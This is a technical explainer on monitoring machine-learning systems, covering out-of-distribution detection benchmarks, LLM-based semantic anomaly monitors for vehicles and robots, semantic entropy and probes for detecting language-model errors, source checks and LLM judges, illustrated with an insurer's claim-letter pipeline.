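*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detectors of odd inputs, provides separate *near* and *far* test sets. The near sets differ from the training data only in meaning, as when a network trained on animals receives a picture of an animal that is not among its classes. The far sets also look obviously different in style, as a picture of a brick wall would to the same network. A far input is therefore usually a signal anomaly as well as a semantic one.

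*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the benchmark, compared about 40 methods. The table gives the AUC in percent for the scores described above, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
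| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

No method did best on every benchmark. Nearest neighbours did best of these four on CIFAR-10, but was worse than plain confidence on the near ImageNet sets. A method called ASH, which simplifies the network's features before calculating the score, reached 95.7% on the far ImageNet sets but only 78.5% on the far CIFAR-10 sets. An operator therefore has to test a detector with their own model and kind of data rather than rely on its reputation.

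All four scores did worse on the near sets. This is partly true by definition on ImageNet, because the researchers sorted its test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test sets by content, and the gap there is much smaller. They also tried counting blurred or redrawn pictures of familiar objects as normal, as an operator might want if the model can still recognise them. This made the task considerably harder for every method.

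Newer networks have made far inputs much easier to detect, but some near inputs remain very difficult. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One was a photo of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. These 655 images come from the same source as the normal ones. Other benchmarks take their odd images from elsewhere, so a detector may pick up on differences in how people collected or photographed them.

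The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of normal images, then measured its miss rate, the share of odd images it also accepted. With a large recent network, the best of 21 detectors missed 1.2% of images in a set of plants and 16.9% in NINCO, a hand-checked near set. It missed 65.0% of the new images. Across eight networks with 26 million to 6.7 billion parameters, miss rates ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%.

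Even these figures overstate the detectors' performance, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, which an operator can't do. However, people had already mistaken each of the 655 images for a member of an ImageNet class, so these images are harder to detect as unfamiliar than a typical unfamiliar photograph.

At the insurer, a detector that accepts 95% of normal photographs would raise about 50 false alarms among 1,000 photographs a day, enough to take up all the reviews the staff can do. If 10 of those photographs showed an unfamiliar kind of damage, a detector with a miss rate of 1.2% would find nearly all of them, while one with a miss rate of 65% would find three or four. The staff would have about the same number of false alarms to review with either detector.

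Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written labels. They asked a language model to name 20 things easily confused with each ImageNet class, and added these names as decoy labels. The detector flagged any image that matched the decoys better than the real classes. This reduced the best miss rate to about 51%. When they used the true names of the odd objects as decoys, which would be impossible in practice, it fell to 6%. The network could therefore distinguish the objects, but the detector needed the right decoy labels to make use of those differences.

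*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a second score to each of 18 existing detectors. The second score improved nearly all results on near inputs, usually without changing the basic method, so the gains depend on how good the original detector was.

Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a detector look much worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. Memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar documents, but the training data included memos, so the detector had correctly treated them as familiar. After he removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the AUC rose to 0.911. He then developed a test for this mistake and applied it to 24 pairs of standard datasets. The test flagged only one pair, which he considers difficult but free of the mistake, so the mistake is probably uncommon in standard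 benchmarks.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Better benchmarks may not be enough if detectors' scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither classifier confidence nor feature distance measures this. Confidence shows how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others, and feature distance shows whether an input has unusual features.

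In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them nearly the same features. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, hardly better than chance. In a larger experiment on ImageNet, the distance worked much better when it used only the most informative directions in feature space. However, the best directions for one kind of odd image were poor for another, so an operator who doesn't know what kind will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

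Networks are less confident on some ordinary ImageNet photographs because they show several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. Confidence-based scores could barely tell these photographs from odd ones, with an AUC of about 0.6. The network was also as confident on some odd images, such as striped textures, as on ordinary ones. Across 14 networks, detectors using logit-based scores missed over 60% of odd images on average when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

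Li and colleagues don't expect a simple fix. Larger networks and more training data helped, but even the largest network they tested gave some normal and odd images features that no detector could separate. Training the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of odd images improved detection on most of their test sets, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. They also reject simply flagging inputs to which a *generative model* assigns low probability. Such a model learns how the inputs themselves are distributed, but whether an input is more likely to have come from another distribution also depends on that distribution.

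Their argument is about recognising inputs from a different distribution, whereas an operator choosing cases for review wants to know whether the model will be wrong. A photograph that might show either hail or collision damage is a false alarm for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it may well be worth reviewing because the network could easily choose the wrong class.

Later experiments also found that these aims can conflict. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that, in several recent studies, methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at predicting a model's own mistakes. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared classifier scores with generative methods on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The classifier scores helped prevent wrong predictions by flagging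 uncertain cases, including ordinary ones, but only the generative methods protected against failures on unfamiliar recordings.

The EEG study explicitly supports the criticism by Li and colleagues, but it gives a more favorable assessment of generative methods. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator could fail badly as a detector. The difference may come from the data, since brain recordings and photographs vary in very different ways. The EEG study recommends combining the two kinds of score and testing them on the model's actual task.

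In a more limited reply, Balachandran accepts that a detector trained only on normal data may lack the information it needs, and his own results support this. After he corrected the benchmark, a classifier given labelled odd examples separated them from normal ones with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. But he points out that the failure with the memos came from a correctable mistake in the test, not from a limit on what detectors can do.

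An operator can also test a score directly against the model's errors. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) does this for models that predict the results of physical simulations, such as the movement of a wave, by plotting each prediction's score against its error. The insurer could do the same with past claims whose correct labels are now known. If the classifier was wrong on 3% of the claims that the detector flagged, that error rate is below the 3.5% at which a review pays for itself, and the staff should spend their time on other claims, even if the flagged ones look unusual.

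## Experiments on monitors of meaning

Researchers have tested semantic-level monitors on inputs mainly with robots and self-driving cars, and on outputs mainly with language models that answer factual questions.

### Describing a scene to a language model

Elhafsi and colleagues built their monitor for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twice a second, it goes through four steps:

1. **Describe.** An object detector searches the camera image for items on a long list of phrases, which combine an object with a place, such as "near the road".
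2. **Ask.** Software inserts the phrases it finds into a fixed prompt for a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003.
3. **Examine each item.** The language model answers four questions: whether the item is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
4. **Classify.** The language model labels each item, and then the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

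The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green traffic light.

The researchers built 69 scenarios by hand. Twenty contained only ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. The others had a stop sign on a billboard, a lorry carrying traffic lights, or something out of place such as an elephant. The monitor detected 92% of the 50 anomalies that came into view, but raised a false alarm on 22% of 1,585 normal observations. At two observations a second, that is a false alarm about every two seconds. The false-alarm rate was 46% near ordinary traffic lights.

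The 92% also reflects lenient scoring. The researchers counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms per observation. In the scenarios with anomalies, the false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. However, under the same scoring, a signal-level detector that measured the object detector's uncertainty caught only 30% of anomalies, and another that used the Mahalanobis distance caught only 48%.

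Most of the mistakes came from the object detector's descriptions. For example, it sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture of one on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. The language model also made mistakes. It flagged "a building by the road" in one scene but not in others, and it once passed a stop sign on a billboard on the grounds that cars should obey stop signs. In both of these scenes, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the model's answer.

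The language model could not replace the older detectors. In a separate test, it caught 9% of the errors made by the car's object detector, while the uncertainty measure caught 80% with a similar number of false alarms. When the object detector makes an error, it gives the language model a wrong but plausible list of objects, which contains no sign of the error.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The monitor flagged 86% of objects that resembled the blocks or bowls and 16% of those that did not. Its flags matched human judgement fairly well but didn't predict whether the robot would fail. With the lookalike objects, the robot failed in 113 of 216 flagged episodes (52%) and in 23 of 34 unflagged ones (68%). It often failed for no visible reason, for example by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the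 table. A monitor that flags only what a person would find confusing can't anticipate such failures.

### A fast check and a slow check

A car can't keep waiting several seconds for a language model to finish its answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the monitor into two stages.

The fast stage compares each new scene with a store of normal ones. Before deployment, a small language model turns the description of every normal scene into an embedding. The similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

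similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. In the simplest version, the monitor finds the stored scene most similar to the new one and raises an alarm if their similarity is below a limit. The researchers set this limit by comparing each stored scene with all the others and choosing the level that would flag 5% of them.

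An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a larger language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared fallbacks to use. On written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 65% and 6%.

Meanwhile, the vehicle must keep its fallbacks possible. Suppose a delivery drone could make an emergency landing in a field or a car park. Its planner continually calculates a route to the customer and a route to each emergency site. The two emergency routes must be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the slow stage may take. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, which usually means slowing down. When the slow stage finishes, the drone can still divert to the field or the car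 park, or carry on to the customer.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen site within a fixed time if an emergency route exists at the start and the answer arrives within K steps. In all 500 simulated scenarios, their planner brought the drone to the site that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for an emergency route only after the alarm in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the language model chose the right site.

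The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. The fast stage took about 0.05 seconds on a real drone's computer, but GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 19 seconds on average. A drone flying at 2.5 metres a second covers 47 metres in that time. In their flights, the researchers used the faster GPT-3.5, which took 3 seconds on average. In one flight, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast stage, and the language model correctly let the drone land. In another, a second drone was already on the landing spot, and the first one diverted.

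The operator still has to choose the emergency sites in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a successor, FORTRESS, which uses models of images and language to propose the fallback goals and identify unsafe areas on the way to them.

The insurer could use the same two stages on claim files, with a simpler fallback, since it only has to hold the letter. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the fast stage would flag about 50 normal files a day. If the slow stage dismissed 90% of those, about 5 would remain. The slow stage would also dismiss some real anomalies. If the fast stage caught 95% of real anomalies and the slow stage independently caught 89%, the insurer would catch about 85%.

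### Comparing images directly

A written description can leave out the detail that matters, so several groups have tried comparing images directly. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) divided each image into 256 patches, calculated an embedding for each, and looked for the most similar patch in a store of normal images. A second version compared whole objects by outlining each object in the image and averaging the patch embeddings within the outline. A filter then removed small isolated flags. This method also shows where in the image the anomaly is.

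The table compares results on the simulated driving scenes by Elhafsi and colleagues, which both later groups reused.

| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with automatic descriptions (Elhafsi and colleagues) | 92% | 22% |
| Text embeddings with correct descriptions (Sinha and colleagues) | 95% | 5% |
| Image embeddings, familiar routes (Sinha and colleagues) | 86% | 5% |
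| Image embeddings, unfamiliar routes (Sinha and colleagues) | 99% | 57% |
| Object embeddings with filter (Ronecker and colleagues) | 44% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (Ronecker and colleagues) | 33% | 3% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Ronecker and colleagues scored every frame separately, which is stricter than counting one alarm per anomaly. Even so, the differences show that detection depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that also takes images, detected 89% of anomalies in Sinha and colleagues' tests when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o detected only a third with a different prompt and stricter scoring.

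The two rows for familiar and unfamiliar routes differ only in the store of normal images. For familiar routes, the store included the same stretches of road without the anomalies. When Sinha and colleagues removed those images, the monitor flagged more than half of normal scenes, because image embeddings also represent scenery. Ronecker and colleagues had the same problem. Their simpler version sometimes flagged a lorry carrying traffic lights because the store lacked that model of lorry, not because of the traffic lights. Even the better version detected only 17% of the frames with a stop sign on a billboard. The store contained both objects, and comparing each object separately can't reveal that the combination is odd.

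Ronecker and colleagues consider their method comparable to GPT-4o, based on F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.47. But their method raised more than five times as many false alarms per normal frame, so an operator who has to stop the car at each alarm would probably prefer GPT-4o.

The simulator also limits all of these results. Its artificial images probably make the monitors look worse than they are, because the object detectors were trained on real photographs. But the scenes contain only three types of anomaly, which the researchers chose in advance, so the results can't show how well a monitor would handle an anomaly that nobody had anticipated.

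### Real robots and real video

Later tests used real images but still had high false-alarm rates. For *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) recorded robot arms performing ten tasks, such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. A person steered the arms, and the recordings included some deliberate failures. They also recorded a robot soldering on its own.

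The monitor FIDeL compares the camera image with recordings of successful attempts and marks the regions that differ. A *vision-language model* (a language model that also accepts images) then receives the current image, a normal image from the same stage of the task, a map of the differences and a description of the task. It classifies the anomaly as harmless, such as a person walking past in the background, or as a failure, such as a spilled cup.

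The complete monitor detected 86% of failures and raised a false alarm on 25% of the other observations. The vision-language model removed many false alarms but also a few correct ones. FIDeL can also miss mistakes that depend on what happened earlier. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each image may look normal.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive movement plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. Sentinel detected over 97% of previously unknown failures in simulation and on real robots. In Rolland and colleagues' comparison, however, it tended to classify observations as normal and probably missed failures visible only on camera.

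*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model on 224 clips from practice material for the British driving-theory test. The model took half a second to classify five seconds of video. It detected 77% of hazards but raised an alarm on 47% of normal samples, so only 38% of its alarms were for real hazards.

Runwal and colleagues nevertheless report that the system met their goal of at least 80% of alarms being real. Their figure of 83% comes from a separate test on still photographs of roads, 79% of which showed damage, so flagging photographs at random would have reached 79%. The model detected 47% of the damaged roads and flagged 38% of the undamaged ones. At those rates, if only 1% of photographs showed damage, about 1% of its alarms would be real. They conclude that the system must not be the only safety layer.

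### Semantic entropy

Monitors of outputs face a similar problem. Suppose the insurer's language model drafts a letter that refuses a hail claim under "clause 9.4, which excludes hail damage to parked cars", but the policy has no clause 9.4. Like the letter that cited the flood exclusion, this one looks normal at the signal level.

People often call any false output of a language model a *hallucination*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) focuses on *confabulations*, which are wrong and arbitrary, so the model may answer differently when asked again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct form of a protein and sometimes another.

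Their method measures how much the meaning of the answer varies:

1. **Sample.** The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. **Group.** Two answers go into the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model or a smaller specialised model checks this.
3. **Measure.** The operator calculates the entropy over the groups. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the *semantic entropy* is

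H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

This version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, needs only the model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues' standard version also needs the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but the simpler version worked about as well.

The insurer could turn the reference in the letter into a question, "Which clause excludes hail damage to parked cars?", and ask it five times. Suppose three answers name clause 9.4, one names 7.2 and one names 11.1. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is

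H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

H is measured in *nats* because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all five answers name clause 9.4 in different words, they form one group with a share of 1, and H is 0. If every answer names a different clause, H is ln 5, or 1.61. An entropy over exact wordings would be 1.61 in both cases, so it would flag harmless variation in style.

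Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "Clause 9.4" entails "a clause in section 9", but the reverse isn't true. This requirement can also separate answers that should count as the same. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service launched, some answers gave the day and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

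The experiments covered 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, with ten sampled answers per question. The measure was AUC, here the probability that a method gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random correct one. Semantic entropy, which needs no labelled examples, reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled examples. The classifier did worse still on a kind of question it had not been trained on.

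These tests counted all wrong answers, including those that semantic entropy isn't meant to catch, so it may detect confabulations better than the AUC of 0.79 suggests. But at that AUC, a randomly chosen correct answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about one time in five. The models were also small or old by today's standards, with at most 70 billion parameters.

Comparing whole letters doesn't work, because a letter makes several claims and a second draft may make different ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split longer texts into separate claims. A language model writes questions to which each claim could be the answer, and the original model then answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method did better overall than asking GPT-4 whether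 each claim was likely to be true.

If a letter has six claims and the insurer asks two questions about each, sampling three answers per question, it needs 36 extra answers per letter. At 1,000 letters a day, that is 36,000 answers before any are checked for entailment. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that groups the answers by their embeddings, which avoids the entailment checks but still needs several answers per question. It may also group answers with opposite meanings together, because sentences such as "the policy covers hail" and "the policy doesn't cover hail" can have similar embeddings.

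### Errors that the model repeats

If the model gives clause 9.4 in every sample, the semantic entropy is 0 and the letter passes. This may happen by chance. A model that names clause 9.4 in 90% of its answers will name it in all of five samples 59% of the time, and in all of ten samples 35% of the time. More samples make this less likely, but they don't help if the model always makes the same mistake, for instance because many other insurers' policies do have such a clause 9.4.

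*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this blind spot. It called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
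| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe with a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was no better than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, and often worse. Because these errors by definition don't vary across samples and correct answers sometimes do, the result follows almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors. It still shows that agreement among samples is not evidence that an answer is true.

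Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If this continues with newer models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes in a model's internal numbers. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled right and wrong answers to one set of questions and tested it on the other set. The probe needs no extra samples, so it takes less compute to run. It still did worse on self-consistent errors.

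Passing each answer through a second model and training another probe on that model's internal activations improved error detection. This helps because models often make different errors. A larger model from another company consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one 14-billion-parameter model made self-consistent errors.

In one test, a probe of the original model had an AUC of 0.825, and a probe of a larger second model had an AUC of 0.874. Combining the two raised this only to 0.879. This result may be more useful to the insurer than the previous ones. If it rents its drafting model and can't inspect the model's internal numbers, it could run an openly available model alongside it and probe that instead. It would still have to label a few hundred or thousand past answers to train the probe.

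*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind of low-compute probe, which estimates semantic entropy itself from the model's internal state. Because such a probe is trained to match semantic entropy, it probably has the same blind spot.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims. The method compares a claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and records whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If 20 entail it, 3 do neither and 2 contradict it, the entropy is 0.64. But the entropy would be 0 whether all 25 entailed the claim or all 25 contradicted it. An operator should therefore check which group the answers fall into as well as how evenly they are spread.

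The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) concludes that no single family of detectors is enough. It reports that methods based on word probabilities tend to flag too much, and that trained detectors may not work on new kinds of error.

### Checking the letter against the policy

The insurer can check the letter against the policy, which contains the answer, whereas a trivia question comes with no such document. This check doesn't require asking the drafting model again, so it can catch a mistake even if the model makes it every time.

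Ordinary software is enough to check clause numbers. It extracts every clause number from the letter and looks it up in the customer's policy. Clause 9.4 isn't in the policy, so the software holds the letter for a person to review. The check takes almost no computing power and would catch the error however often the model repeated it.

The lookup would pass the letter that refuses a hail claim under the flood exclusion, because that exclusion exists. To catch this error, the insurer needs to compare meanings:

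1. Split the letter into separate claims, such as "your policy excludes this damage".
2. Find the passages in the policy and the claim file that bear on each claim.
3. Ask an entailment model whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. Hold the letter if any claim lacks support.

The flood clause and the claim file together don't support the refusal, because the file describes hail. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which entailment correlated with how faithful a text was to its source. But even if the entailment model wrongly rejects only 2% of supported claims, it will hold about 15% of correct letters that contain eight claims each, or 150 a day. The insurer could limit the check to the claims that justify a refusal.

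The second step can also fail. If the search misses the relevant passage, a true claim will seem unsupported. If it retrieves last year's policy, which did contain clause 9.4, the check will approve the incorrect letter. A source check measures whether the letter agrees with the documents, so it will not catch errors in the documents.

Some operators apply the same idea before the model writes anything. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that medical systems retrieve passages from an approved collection and write answers from them, which makes it easier for the system to decline when it finds no evidence. The insurer could likewise give the drafting model the customer's policy, but it should still check the letter afterwards, because a model can cite the wrong clause even with the right policy in its prompt.

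### LLM judges

A source check doesn't show whether a letter is clear, answers the customer's question or explains how to appeal. The insurer could check such requirements with an LLM judge given a written list of criteria.

With a criterion such as "Is this a good letter?", the judge would probably miss the invented clause because the letter is well written. A better criterion is "For every clause the letter cites, copy its wording from the attached policy, or write 'not found'." The judge then needs the policy too. Software can also check that the copied wording occurs in the policy, in case the judge also invents clause 9.4.

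The driving experiments show how sensitive such verdicts can be to the prompt. In the test on photographs of roads, Runwal and colleagues' model detected 47% of the damaged roads with a detailed prompt that listed types of damage and required a fixed output format. With a shortened prompt it detected 6%, and with a minimal one it produced no usable answers. Examples in the prompt can also mislead the model. Elhafsi and colleagues found that their language model tended to copy the reasoning in the examples. Without examples, its answers were more original but less relevant and reliable.

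Their reordered lists also showed that a verdict can depend on the order of the material. The insurer can test for this by shuffling the attachments, or by swapping two drafts if the judge compares them, and checking whether the verdict changes. It can test for a preference for length by adding polite filler to letters that staff have already rated and checking whether the judge gives the longer versions better marks.

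A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. When Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, the AUC on self-consistent errors was between 0.53 and 0.75. If the drafting model always mistakenly produces clause 9.4, it may well accept that clause when used as the judge. A judge from a different model family is less likely to share the mistake, especially if it can consult the policy.

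To find out how far it can trust the judge, the insurer should compare the judge's verdicts with its staff's. The share of letters on which they agree can mislead when few letters are bad. Suppose the staff rate 200 letters and reject 10. A judge that approves every letter agrees with them 95% of the time, but it is useless because it catches none of the bad letters. A second judge that rejects 8 of the 10 bad letters and 12 of the 190 good ones is useful, yet it agrees with the staff only 93% of the time.

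*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the staff would agree if each kept the same rejection rate but chose which letters to reject at random. For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is 95%, the same as its actual agreement, so κ is 0. The other judge rejects 10% of letters and the staff reject 5%, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%, and κ is (0.93 − 0.86)/0.14, or 0.5.

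Even then, the insurer would not know the judge's catch rate very precisely. With 8 out of 10 bad letters caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. At these rates, the judge would also reject 40 of the day's 50 bad letters and 60 of the 950 good ones, for a total of 100, which is twice as many as the staff can review.

If two members of staff often disagree on whether a letter is clear, no judge can agree closely with both. The insurer should therefore first have two people rate some of the same letters separately, and measure their agreement. If they can't agree on how to apply a criterion, the insurer should rewrite it.

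A judge is more reliable if it has the correct answer to compare with. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues used a language model to mark answers against known correct ones. The insurer's judge usually has no correct letter to compare with, so results from such tests may not apply to it.

### When the judge changes

If the judge's supplier updates it, the insurer's measurements may change even though its letters have not. Suppose the old judge rejected 2% of good letters and the new one rejects 6%. Rejections would rise from about 20 to 60 a day, and the insurer may conclude that its drafting model has become worse.

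Even a technical change, such as storing a model's internal numbers in fewer bits to save memory, can have a large effect. Runwal and colleagues tested the same vision-language model at 16 bits and at 4 bits. On still images, the 4-bit version did slightly better than an 8-bit one. On video, the 4-bit version detected only 11% of hazards, compared with 77% for the 16-bit version. Yet the 4-bit version had higher overall accuracy on video, 69% against 60%, because it classified almost everything as normal and most samples were normal. An operator who tracked only overall agreement with human labels would have thought the change was an improvement.

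The insurer can protect itself by keeping the judge on one exact version, as Ronecker and colleagues did when they recorded the dated release of GPT-4o they used. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the insurer also needs a fixed set of letters with human verdicts. Before switching versions, it runs the old and new ones on that set with the same prompt and compares what share of bad letters each catches and what share of good letters each rejects.

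The set must contain enough bad letters to reveal a change in the catch rate. If the rate falls from 80% to 60%, the number caught in a set with 10 bad letters would drop from about 8 to 6, which could easily be chance. With 100 bad letters, the drop from about 80 to 60 would be clear. The insurer might have to collect bad letters for months, or write some itself. Invented errors are quicker to produce but may be easier to spot than real ones.

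Correcting the judge with a random sample of human reviews, as in prediction-powered risk monitoring, keeps the estimated share of bad letters accurate after an update. But it doesn't identify which unreviewed letters are bad, so the letter with clause 9.4 could still reach the customer.

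## Experiments on pictures of input data

An automatic test can only detect the kind of change it was built for, but a person looking at a picture of the data may notice something that nobody thought to test for. However, any two-dimensional picture of data with many features leaves out some information, and some pictures show patterns that aren't in the data.

### Histograms and scatter plots

A *histogram* divides a feature's range into bins and shows the number of cases in each as a bar. The insurer could draw one a day for each of its 14 features and compare each feature's histograms side by side to see when it changed. If the web form starts sending pence instead of pounds, the amounts jump a hundredfold overnight. A single extreme value can make a histogram hard to read. If 20 equal bins cover the range from zero to the £240,000 claim for a small hatchback, each bin is £12,000 wide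 and nearly all other claims fall into the first. A logarithmic scale avoids this.

Histograms can't show how features vary together. Suppose the value of the car and the amount claimed have a correlation of +0.8 in the reference data, so expensive cars usually have large claims. The correlation then changes to −0.8, while each feature keeps the same bell-shaped distribution. Of the day's 1,000 claims, about 500 still involve a car of above-average value, and about 500 are still for an above-average amount. But the number of claims that are above average on both falls from about 400 to about 100. The histograms all look the same, and tests that examine one feature at a time can't detect the change.

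A *scatter plot* of the two features, with one dot per claim, shows the change at once. The dots used to slope upward from left to right, and now they slope downward.

However, 14 features form 91 pairs, so somebody has to choose which pairs to plot or look through a grid of small plots. Even then, a change may not show in any of the 91 plots. Suppose three features are yes-or-no answers, and every reference claim has either one "yes" or three, with all four combinations equally common. If every new claim has either no "yes" or two, again with all four combinations equally common, each pair of answers looks the same as before.

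### Principal components

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) combines many features into one plot:

1. Subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that amounts in pounds don't outweigh ages in years.
2. Find the direction in which the cases vary most. This is the first principal component, a weighted sum of the features.
3. Find the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variation.
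4. Use each case's position along these two directions as its coordinates on the plot.

In the correlation example, the first component is the sum of the two standardised features and accounts for 90% of the variation. Their difference accounts for the other 10%. After the change, these shares swap. If the insurer plots the new claims on the old axes, the points spread less along the first axis and more along the second. But if its software recalculates the components every day, the difference becomes the first component and the plot looks the same as before. The insurer should therefore calculate the axes from the reference data and keep them fixed.

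With all 14 features, a plot of two components leaves out 12 directions, and a change along one of those won't show. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape*, a review of methods for genetic data, describes PCA as fast and good at preserving large-scale distances, but often worse at separating classes. It is also a poor choice when the variation is spread over many components, which may well be true of text embeddings with hundreds of numbers. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE and UMAP.

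### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

PCA tries to preserve variation, whereas *t-SNE* tries to keep neighbours together. It works as follows:

1. For each case, give every other case a share of its attention in proportion to exp(−distance²/2σ²), so that close cases get large shares.
2. Choose σ for each case so that its effective number of neighbours equals a setting called the *perplexity*. Then average the two shares for each pair of cases.
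3. Place all the cases on a flat map and calculate similar shares from the distances there, using 1/(1 + distance²).
4. Move the points little by little to bring the map's shares closer to the original ones.

Suppose three other claims lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a given claim. With σ = 1, their shares are 81%, 18% and 1%, which is a perplexity of 1.7. With σ = 3, the shares are 40%, 34% and 26%, and the perplexity is nearly 3. A map made with a low perplexity is therefore based on the very closest claims, and raising the perplexity brings in more distant ones.

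*UMAP* links each case to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones, and then arranges the points on a map so that they form a similar network. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP is faster than t-SNE and arguably preserves more of the overall structure. Its main settings are the number of neighbours, 15 by default, and the minimum distance between points, which controls how tightly they pack.

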